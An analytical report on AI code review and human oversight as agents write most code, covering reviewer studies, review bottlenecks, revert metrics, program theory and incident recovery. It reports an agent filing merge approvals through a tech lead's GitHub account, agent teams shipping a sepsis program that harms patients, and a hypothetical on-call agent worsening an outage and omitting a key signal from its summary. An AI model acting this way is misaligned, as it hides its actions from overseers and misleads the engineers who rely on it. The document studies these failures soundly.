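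Claude Opus 5.5 at its default effort accepted 47% of the wrong patches and cost about nine cents a review. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, that reviewer would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. This is worth the cost, but it still lets through nearly half the faults that the first tests missed.

The stricter tests may have demanded too much. An AI judge decided that the original request did not require the tested behaviour in 32 of the 55 cases and clearly required it in only 6. Opus at its default effort rejected 5 of those 6. Reviewers also described the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong patch. They may have judged that the defect didn't matter, which a team could correct with better instructions, or that nobody had asked for the missing behaviour.

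Repeated reviews by the same AI catch more faults than one review, but fewer than independent reviews would. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a small Claude model write short Python functions and an OpenAI model review them. All 110 faulty functions had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single review caught 10.7% of them, and eight reviews together caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. If each review had missed faults independently, eight would have caught about 60%.

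Some faults are hard to catch because the specification is unclear. The first three groups of reviewers never flagged 57 of the faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the specification did not settle the right answer. A reviewer that has only the specification can't reliably catch such a fault, whichever company made the model, but someone who knows what the customer wanted might.

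### The same model or a different one

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test. It tried every pairing of two models as writer and reviewer on 116 recent contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code, and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one. The table shows how many final programs passed hidden tests.

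| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts, so it could catch many of its own mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of them. Each also broke a few working drafts, which left Claude ahead by only six problems, and that lead may be explained by Claude being the stronger programmer. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it repaired 3 drafts and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with one that failed. The result shows that a second model can make code worse, although a reviewer that could only comment or reject would not have done this damage.

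*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much reviewers' findings overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two Claude reviews together found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer. The results are also uncertain because an automatic matcher decided which errors each reviewer had found, and Claude's count varied widely across three rounds of reviews (56, 37 and 29).

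The published counts give estimates of ρ. Song's Claude and GPT reviewers both missed 65 errors, which gives a correlation of about 0.31. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus at default effort and the much cheaper Haiku at high effort both rejected 22 of the 55 wrong patches. Opus alone rejected another 7 and Haiku another 5, which gives a correlation of about 0.57. If two reviewers each missed 10% of faults, both would miss 3.8% of faults at the first correlation and 6.1% at the second, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The correlation was lower for the pair from different developers, which is consistent with the argument about shared training. But the two experiments used different kinds of faults, so this comparison is only suggestive.

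Dong found a much larger gap on scientific code. The model that wrote the code caught 46.9 percentage points fewer of the faulty pieces than the reviewer from another company. Part of the difference arose because the outside reviewer objected more readily. It also flagged 36.0% of the correct pieces, against 18.0% for the model that wrote the code, when the instructions made clear which step to review. On the short Python functions, a stronger Claude model blocked far fewer faulty programs than the OpenAI reviewer. But when Dong counted every concern, however minor, the Claude model flagged more of the faulty programs, 59.1% against 34.5%. It also raised more concerns about correct code.

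Models vary widely in how well they review their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models rewrote old code and then judged whether their rewrites behaved the same way as the original. Of 262 rewrites that had changed the behaviour, the models approved 31.7%. Five models approved almost none, while five others approved between 20% and 100%. The models that made the most mistakes were not necessarily the worst at spotting them. A team can test each candidate reviewer on faults that the model writing its code is known to have made, rather than assume that this model is a poor reviewer or that a rival's model is a good one.

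### A convincing diagnosis of the wrong fault

An AI reviewer reads the writer's explanation as well as the code, and a wrong explanation can be persuasive. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in December 2025, describes such a case. A developer was running Vendetect, the company's tool for finding code copied between two codebases, when it crashed. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function that repeatedly calls itself. Such functions can exhaust a Python program's memory for nested calls. Claude rewrote the function and opened a detailed pull request.

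The engineer had written that function months earlier and found the diagnosis plausible. With Claude's change, the crash disappeared, but Vendetect's output was empty and its tests were failing. The engineer also knew the function would never call itself more than a few times, so the danger Claude described could not arise.

He restored the old code, reproduced the crash and found the cause within minutes. The developer's codebase contained two files whose names differed only in the case of one letter. Macs normally treat such names as identical, so Git, the program that manages the files, reported an error. Vendetect had passed on that error correctly but buried it under technical details, so the right fix was to make the message clearer.

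An AI reviewer could have rejected Claude's change by running the existing tests, but they would not have revealed the real cause. If the tests had been weaker, a reviewer who checked only that the crash was gone would have approved a tool that no longer worked. This is a single case with a model that newer ones have surpassed, and a current agent might well notice the Git error. But the engineer knew how people used the function, and that was not written in the code, so a model that is better at reading code would not necessarily know it.

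The same engineer asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to translate into Python a small C function that adds one to a number. All three gave the same answer, and none mentioned that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. He presents this as an oversight shared by three companies' models. The example is debatable because C leaves the result undefined when the number gets too large, so a correct program should never depend on it.

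### Nine agents and nobody responsible

Even a model that can recognise a fault may not look for it when it works in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

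A single agent wrote the whole program, while in a team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with the model's ability.

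The researchers used an AI model to analyse the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, and to fix the problem when they did discover it. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. The link between the behaviours and the single agents' advantage was weaker on the news task. Each programmer on a team had done its own part and left responsibility for the whole program to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

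Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these consistently closed the gap between the teams and the single agents. A group chat partly helped with two of the models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis task, this was effective with three of the five models. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the teams matched the single agents on that task with every model, and nearly always came close on the other task.

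The experiment used only Claude models, and it measured how agents settled a conflict between safety and cost, not whether they could spot an ordinary bug. But it has a practical lesson for a software factory, where many agents each handle one change. If each reviewer approves only a small piece, nobody may be checking whether the pieces work together, and *SpecBench* found that agents' programs often fail when their parts have to work together. The lead doesn't have to be a better or different model.

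### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI reviewers look much better when they search existing software for security flaws. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a test on 56 vulnerabilities in code that GPT models had written for real developers. Detection and repair rates rose from about 50% in October 2024 to between 75 and 80% in September 2025. In the later round, two OpenAI models detected 46 and 44 of the flaws and Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45, so the OpenAI models had no visible handicap in reviewing code written by their own developer's models.

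The researchers had found the flaws with static analysis tools and confirmed them by hand, so the test leaves out any flaws those tools can't detect. The models also raised false alarms. They suggested several possible vulnerabilities in a file that contained a single harmless line, which wrote a message to a log.

AI has since found thousands of flaws in software that people had already written, reviewed and released, but repairs have not kept up. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were marked as fixed, although the ledger may lag behind actual repairs.

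These discoveries are strong evidence that AI can find flaws people would have missed. They also show that the repair rate in the simple model of accumulating faults depends on more than detection, because someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get users to install it. Agents can help with all of this, but the outages that followed hurried security patches in November 2026 show the danger of rushing.

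### How human reviewers compare

Published scores for AI reviewers are easy to mistake for comparisons with people. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight leading models detected only 15 to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. The test counts only the issues those reviewers raised, so the human score is 100% by definition, and an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a fault they missed.

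*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) instead scores reviewers against known defects, and the best AI systems caught about a third of them. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, yet it detected only 8.1% of the defects, so a team should not judge a reviewer by how sensible its comments seem. *CR-Bench-v2* concludes that AI should assist human reviewers and not decide what to merge. That may be right, but a catch rate of one third supports this advice only if people do better on the same defects or catch different ones.

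Some evidence suggests that human reviewers do no better than AI reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that AI critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that people share blind spots too. None of these recent experiments gave the same faulty changes to both AI reviewers and busy engineers with a normal amount of time.

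Adding a human reviewer could be worthwhile even if the person catches fewer mistakes than the AI. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 38% of the wrong patches got past both Opus and Haiku. Suppose a person replaced Haiku and caught only 40% of the wrong patches, compared with Haiku's 49%. By the formula for shared misses, Opus and the person would still let fewer through than the two models did if the correlation between their misses was below about 0.4. A team would need to know the correlation between human and AI misses before it stopped reading code, and none of these experiments measured it.

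## How human oversight changes as the volume of code grows

A person may catch faults that several AI reviewers all miss, but only if they have time to read the code. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with writing because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. An AI agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

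### The arithmetic of reading

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. If each change takes one person ten minutes to read, reviewing them all would have required about 52 people reading for eight hours a day in May and at least 625 by September.

The September figure may be for the busiest day rather than a typical one. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. At 17,000 a day, the reading would still take about 354 people. The system that stored Anthropic's code also could not handle the growth. Seven people built a replacement, and the company switched over within five months, but there is no similar way to make people read faster.

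Whether people can do the reading depends less on the total than on how much each engineer produces. If each engineer makes n changes a day, and r people each spend t minutes reading every change, then on average

minutes of reading per engineer per day = n × r × t

The average time each developer spends reading changes depends on the number of changes per developer, regardless of the company's size. Around 2015, Google's 25,000 developers committed about 16,000 changes on a typical workday, not counting automated ones. If one person spent ten minutes reading each change, that would average about six minutes per developer per day. LeadDev reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, was handling about 250 pull requests a month, or eight or nine a day, compared with an average of 12 a month in some studies. If everyone on a team worked at his rate, each would spend nearly an hour and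 a half a day reading. At 48 changes per developer per day, reading would fill an eight-hour day.

Ten minutes is enough to review a one-line fix but far too little for the average change in OpenAI's million-line project, which is 670 lines. Agents also add a reader, because people who ask an agent for a change have to read it, whereas they would already know what was in a change they had typed themselves. Under the same review rules, the number of readers per change, r, therefore rises from one to two.

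AI review isn't limited by people's time, but it still costs money. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review for a service in which several agents examine each pull request. That is the cost of ten minutes of a person's time at $90 to $150 an hour. Reviewing 30,000 changes a day at that price would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day. Much cheaper reviews exist, but the nine-cent ones that Shen and colleagues tested let through nearly half of the wrong patches. The main advantage of AI review is that a company can increase the amount it buys twelvefold in four months.

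### How reading gives way

A team with more code than it can read has several ways to read less, and each lets more faults escape.

| What people do | What escapes them |
| --- | --- |
| Read every line | Faults that appear only in use or depend on code outside the change |
| Read what looks risky | Faults in changes that look harmless, and designs that worsen a little at a time |
| Approve without comment | Most faults that take thought to find, and whether anyone read the change |
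| Watch only reverts and incidents | Any fault that has not yet caused visible trouble |

In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. Other answers that Kerner reports suggest that much of the review is shallow. Two-thirds of respondents said pull requests had grown, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

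In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. This is compatible with the 82%, because a person can read a change after an agent has reviewed it. The survey also found that 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but someone who checks only the flagged code won't find problems the tool missed elsewhere.

Reading only the risky changes can save a lot of effort, but it leaves some faults unreviewed. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are risky and 10% of those contain a fault, compared with 1% of the other 900. People who read only the risky 100 do a tenth of the reading and review 10 of the 19 faulty changes, but never see the other nine. Sorting the changes correctly is also difficult. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention, and only 18%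 said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. A slow decline in design may never look risky, because each change can seem harmless by itself. For example, forty small changes can leave an online shop with five different ways to calculate a discount.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 public repositories. Excluding trivial changes and the work of bots, 62% of approvals contained no words. Reviewers gave pull requests of more than 1,000 lines about a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. Reviewsaur sells a tool that gives people a short quiz on each change, so it benefits if customers believe that reviewers aren't reading the code.

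Reviewsaur acknowledges that a reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it. The reviewer may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or discussed it in person. Only 509 approvals arrived faster than anyone could have read the change.

The trend is also less clear than the company suggests. In 41 repositories that were active throughout, silent approvals made up 56.6% of the total in 2019, 50% in 2022 and 63.8% in 2026. Reviewsaur compares each repository with its own past and finds a change of −0.8 points before 2022 and a rise of 8.4 points afterward, so it calls the earlier period flat. But the yearly figures fall by 6.6 points and then rise by 13.8, so part of the recent rise may be a return to the 2019 level.

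Reviewers at some companies have become more demanding instead. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a Harvard study of 718 firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more tasks. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. Some of this may reflect stricter approval rules that firms introduced after outages. One junior engineer could get changes approved only by a senior colleague, who looked at them about once a week. These firms seem to have given up most of the extra speed to keep their standards.

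At the other extreme, Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, says he no longer reads code and advises others to stop too, except where a failure would threaten lives or critical infrastructure. Agents write and test his code, another model checks their evidence, and he questions that model about exceptions. This approach depends on good records of what goes wrong, which many organisations don't have. In LeadDev's survey, 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, fewer than the 30% that track AI token use.

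### The Claude Code team's layers

The team that builds Claude Code combines these approaches. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, October 2026). The team has its own repository, so its work is not included in the 30,000 merges a day. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents.

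Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the first agent's earlier work. Once the pull request is open, automatic checks run on several operating systems while a group of agents searches for bugs. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system posts only the bugs that pass the vote, ranked by severity. A separate review checks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

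A program called a classifier then sorts each change by risk, which determines whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two people. Changes to some parts of the product always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the checks. After approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the code. New features start behind a "flag", a switch that can turn them off without a new release, and Anthropic's employees try them before other users do.

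Voting reduces false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that none of the searching agents reported, and it may discard a real one. Adding more searching agents helps. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told O'Reilly that the team plotted how many bugs the reviewer found against the number of agents and the thoroughness of the review, then chose the most intensive version. After Anthropic introduced AI review, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Not every comment identifies a fault, but the low starting figure suggests that people weren't carefully reading every change before AI review was introduced.

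The team also tests the reviewer on past incidents and keeps a change to its instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. This is a better basis for trust than most teams have, but every incident is a fault that somebody noticed, so the score doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds the kind of flaw that stays hidden for a year. According to Anthropic's documentation, the commercial version looks by default for bugs that would break live software, not for missing tests. Customers can widen the search by adding their own guidance.

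The team now relies on Claude for some of the knowledge that people used to gain by reviewing each other's code. When employees want to know who made a change, Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* advises them to work out what they actually need to know and ask Claude. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase.

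### Fifty rounds in one night

One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

An AI reviewer can nearly always find something else to question, and every repair gives it new code to examine. On one of paddo's projects, each round of review found more bugs in the handling of refunds. Many were real, but some may have come from the previous round's repairs. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem with the new storage system. In a passage Willison quotes, the company says AI review "can also be myopic" and that engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to meet hypothetical concerns.

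To stop reviews from going on endlessly, OpenAI's team told reviewers to lean towards merging. The three-round limit seems safer, because it treats a long dispute as a sign that the approach may be wrong. It helps most if a person then examines the approach, but new tools make it easier for authors to stay out of the review. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched a set of review agents for GitHub in November. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, says that on the Claude Code team, an agent often answers reviewers' comments and fixes failed checks, so the pull request has already changed by the time its author returns.

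### A second opinion from the same model

The main complaint in paddo's critique is that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so extra votes may repeat the same mistake. After Claude reviews his code, he has other companies' models review it too. He could match the two reviews to the same change in 51 cases, and the second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. One bug made the system count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

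These figures are less striking than they look. The 51 reviews covered few separate changes, the 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Claude had also reviewed the code at medium effort, and paddo didn't check how many of the bugs a second Claude review would have found. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same GPT model found nearly as many errors as two reviews by different models. The bugs are still good evidence that code approved by one Claude review can contain serious faults, but they don't show how many would get past the Claude Code team's heavier process.

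### When an agent signs as a person

On the Claude Code team, an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The fintech company Bashi AI had no such rule. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), also AI-generated, summarises a paper by Adam Manji, Bashi AI's technical lead. Of 263 merges that needed a second person's approval, 71 had only an approval that an agent had filed through Manji's GitHub account. GitHub recorded these approvals as his, and he couldn't tell which ones he had decided himself because he had kept no list.

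This happened at Bashi AI without anyone skipping a rule. The agent used a person's login, and the records showed the required second approval every time. Pipeline Mag reports that GitHub prevents its own Copilot agent from doing this, but not other companies' agents that use a person's login. The remedy is to give agents their own accounts and deny them access to the settings that control approval.

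Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a product that separates the two kinds of approval. A company writes a policy that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. The tool reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. The company still has to decide which parts are safe to leave to Claude, and LeadDev's survey suggests that many teams would find this hard.

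### What a falling revert rate means

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share that it had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang gives a rate, so the number of reverts may still have risen. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 2% of them, or 20. If merges exactly doubled by September and the share fell by exactly 40%, to 1.2%, the team reverted 24 of 2,000. Both published changes are minimums, so the actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

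The share can also fall without any improvement in the code. If agents split the same work into twice as many pull requests and the same number go wrong, the share halves. Recent changes have also had less time to fail. Suppose half of all reverts come within two weeks of merging and the rest about three months later. A count at the start of October would include nearly all the eventual reverts for June's changes but at most half of those for September's. The share would seem to have fallen by half or more. A fair comparison would give every change the same amount of time, for example by counting only reverts within 14 days of merging.

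Old faults often don't lead to a revert. Microsoft could not undo the July update that brought down its email service in November, so its engineers wrote a new update to fix it. The Claude Code team sometimes repairs faults this way too, and the repair then appears in the records as an ordinary pull request. Incident figures include old faults that cause visible damage, but not duplicate code, such as a second discount function, or a design that slows every later change.

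This is a serious weakness because the team uses reverts and incidents to judge how much human review it can give up. Suppose one change in every 200 contains a fault that careful reading would catch but that otherwise takes a year to show. A team that merges 200 changes a day and stops reading them adds one such fault every working day. Its revert and incident rates stay level for a year, so stopping seems harmless, but by then the code contains about 250 of these faults.

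People could check the code by reading a random sample of changes. If they read 300 and find no serious fault, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 changes contains a serious fault those readers would recognise. At ten minutes per change, this takes 50 hours, however many changes the team merges. Sampling estimates how common faults are but doesn't fix the ones in unread changes. If the team merges 30,000 changes a day, a fault rate of 1 in 100 would still mean 300 faulty changes a day. Ten minutes may also be too short to find a fault that develops slowly.

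The published figures are good evidence that the team's process did not quickly break down when its output doubled. But they cover about four months, which is too short to show whether faults that develop slowly are building up.

### Who answers for a change

LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. The Claude Code team has a similar principle, "You land it, you own it". GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, including for understanding what it does.

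Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* argues that engineers who only approve finished work take the blame for results they couldn't control. By then the code is written, and rejecting it feels like holding everyone up. Photoroom's answer is to involve engineers earlier, while they can still shape the decision. This would also reduce the reading, since discussing a design takes much less time than checking a thousand lines of code that follow from it.

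CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company holds engineers responsible by counting the defects each one introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews all of that engineer's changes until their record improves.

The problem is harder for open-source projects, because strangers can use agents to send them changes with almost no effort, and volunteers have to review those changes. The Zig programming language project bans AI-written contributions. The ban reduces the number of changes that reach reviewers, but it depends partly on contributors' honesty, because nobody can reliably recognise AI-written code. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted code as long as a person takes responsibility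 for it, which gives contributors a reason to read the code before they send it.

Zig's rule wouldn't work for a company whose agents write 90% of its code. Linux's rule could, and it resembles the Claude Code team's principle of ownership. But neither a person's name on a change nor an approval without comments proves that the person has read it.

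## Whether engineers can repair a system they did not write

To repair a failing system, an engineer needs general skills that apply in any programming job, such as reading code and narrowing down a fault, and knowledge that applies only to that system. An excellent programmer who joined an online shop yesterday can debug its code, but doesn't know that the shop recalculates every price at two in the morning, or that the accountants once insisted on rounding discounts down. If agents write the code and nobody reads it, a whole team of good programmers can lack this knowledge.

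### The theory behind a program

Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers' main product is their own knowledge of the program, which he called its "theory", and that code and documents are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the real world and why it was designed that way, and can see how a new demand fits the existing program. Naur thought documents could never fully convey this knowledge, because it depends on recognizing similarities that nobody can define, as people do with faces or the taste of wine.

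He gives two cases as evidence. In the first, group B wanted to extend a compiler that group A had written. Group B had the annotated code, long design notes and personal advice from group A, but in several of its main proposals it ignored features described at length in the notes and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. Group A's members saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

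The second case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, and they diagnosed problems using their memory and the annotated code. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when it needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. Newcomers can keep a program alive by working beside people who know it. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to revive a dead program from its documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the code and solve the problem afresh. By this account, a program that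 AI agents wrote and nobody read is dead from the start, unless an agent can hold its theory.

### Whether an agent can rebuild the theory

An agent might recognise that a new demand resembles an old one even if, as Naur argued, the similarity cannot be defined. Neural networks already recognise faces although nobody has written down the criteria. It is more useful to ask how well an agent that rereads the codebase can do the three things Naur listed.

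An agent can usually explain what each piece of code does and which part of the business it serves, much faster than a newcomer could. It is harder for an agent to explain why the code was written that way, because the reasons may not be in the code. If the shop rounds discounts down, an agent can suggest a plausible reason, but it can't know what the accountants said unless someone wrote it down. Teams can preserve more of these reasons by keeping specifications and records of decisions.

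The evidence on fitting new demands into an existing program is mixed. The best models fix nearly all the problems in SWE-bench Verified without consulting the people who wrote the code, so the text alone is enough for many repairs. But Naur's concern was that many different edits can produce the same correct behaviour while only some of them suit the design, and tests can't show which. In crewAI, agents' new functions overlapped with existing ones more than people's did, which looks a lot like group B's mistake. To test this directly, researchers could give agents and new engineers the same documents, ask both to extend a program, and have its original programmers judge the results without knowing who wrote which.

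### The hardest cases and the least practice

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge wrote that operators of an automated plant lack long-term knowledge of how it behaves, which develops only through use and fades without it. They also lack a sense of what the plant is doing at the moment they take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get this sense, but someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act on very little information.

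In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026), Sylvain Kalache, who used to help keep LinkedIn running and now works for the incident-response company Rootly, argues that engineers learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents, and that AI is now taking over those incidents. He predicts that the average recovery time will fall but complex incidents will take far longer to resolve. Great Circle (2026) gives an example of what engineers lose: someone who worked on a service last week may notice a wrong-looking reading that someone who hasn't touched it for months will miss.

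### An outage, step by step

A hypothetical outage at the online shop shows how the two arguments combine. Every night at 02:00 a program recalculates prices, and the checkout can't read the price table until it finishes. This used to take seconds. In August an agent changed the program to compare every product with every discount code, and nobody read the change. A marketing campaign has since added thousands of codes, so tonight the program will run for hours.

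| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 02:04 | An alert reports that a third of checkouts are failing. |
| 02:06 | The agent on call finds errors about database connections and a release from 01:50. It blames the release and reverts it, with no effect. |
| 02:18 | The agent raises the limit on connections. More requests now queue for the locked table, and product pages start failing too. |
| 02:35 | The agent wakes an engineer. Its summary blames the connections and omits the price program, which has reported no error. |
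| 03:20 | After 45 minutes on the wrong problem, the engineer goes back to the raw data and finds that every stuck request is waiting for the price table. |
| 04:10 | The engineer has learned enough about the price program to know it is safe to stop halfway. The shop recovers. |

The outage lasts 126 minutes. The agent's attempts take up the first 31 minutes, the wrong diagnosis takes up the next 45, and learning an unfamiliar program takes up the last 50. Someone who had built the price program might have suspected it as soon as they saw the time of the alert, and would have known whether they could safely stop it.

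Engineers who study incidents expect failures of this kind. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, describes a similar hypothetical case. An AI leaves a vital signal out of its summary and confidently proposes a common fault, so the engineer overlooks a rarer one. Allspaw expects the company to conclude that the engineer should have checked, although it rewarded speed and never treated checking as work. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents will try to fix a problem, make it worse, and still be making changes when people step in. The engineers will then have to understand the agents' behaviour as well as the original fault.

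The agent's first mistake, blaming a release because it came just before the alert, reflects a known weakness. Drawing on his reliability work at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is extremely good at searching logs but has trouble telling causes from coincidences. Newer models may do better.

In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long recommends letting agents look at a system during an incident but not change it. That would have stopped the shop's agent from raising the connection limit, but an engineer would also have to get up for every routine fault. DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) describes a compromise at OneUptime, where an agent investigates and writes a fix before waking someone to approve it. OneUptime's 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week, nearly 23,000 each,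 and read almost none of them. An engineer who has never seen the code can check that the tests pass, but can't easily judge whether the fix addresses the real cause.

### How long recovery takes

Kalache gives no measurements, and his prediction is hard to test using the average length of incidents, which can fall even when complex incidents take longer. Suppose a company has 90 routine incidents a year that last an hour each and 10 complex ones that last four hours each. The average is 78 minutes. If AI cuts the routine incidents to 10 minutes and the complex ones double to eight hours, the average falls to 57 minutes.

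The company might be right to accept this, because its total downtime falls from 130 hours a year to 95. The total would exceed 130 hours only if complex incidents took more than 11.5 hours each. A shop may prefer fewer total hours, but a hospital may worry much more about a single eight-hour failure.

Looking only at the incidents people handle would mislead in the other direction, making engineers seem less capable than they are. Once AI takes the 90 routine incidents, people's average time rises from 78 minutes to four hours even if they are as capable as before, because only hard cases remain. A fairer test would plant the same faults in a copy of the system every year and time the engineers who try to fix them.

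*The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, by J. Paul Reed, gives the only published estimate of how much AI lengthened an outage, based on a single case. A team was running two versions of a service, one written in Java and one in Go. The Go version mishandled a rare condition, so the team had AI translate the relevant Java code. The team knew little Go, the service's original author had left, and nobody had asked for tests. The translated code caused a second incident, and the repairs took days. Reed thinks AI made the outage two to three times as long, but says he can't prove it. The team lacked the necessary knowledge before it used AI, which mainly allowed it to release a repair that nobody there could check.

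Reed also reports an experiment in which nurses performed 53 to 67% better with AI predictions when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If those were the only two possibilities, the AI would have to be right about 64% of the time for the nurses to do as well on average as they would without it. This is a rough guide at best, because most predictions fall between the extremes and nurses are not engineers. Misleading predictions did less harm when the AI explained the data without recommending a conclusion. For the engineer at the shop, a list of what had changed since midnight might have been more useful than a diagnosis.

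### Measuring comprehension debt

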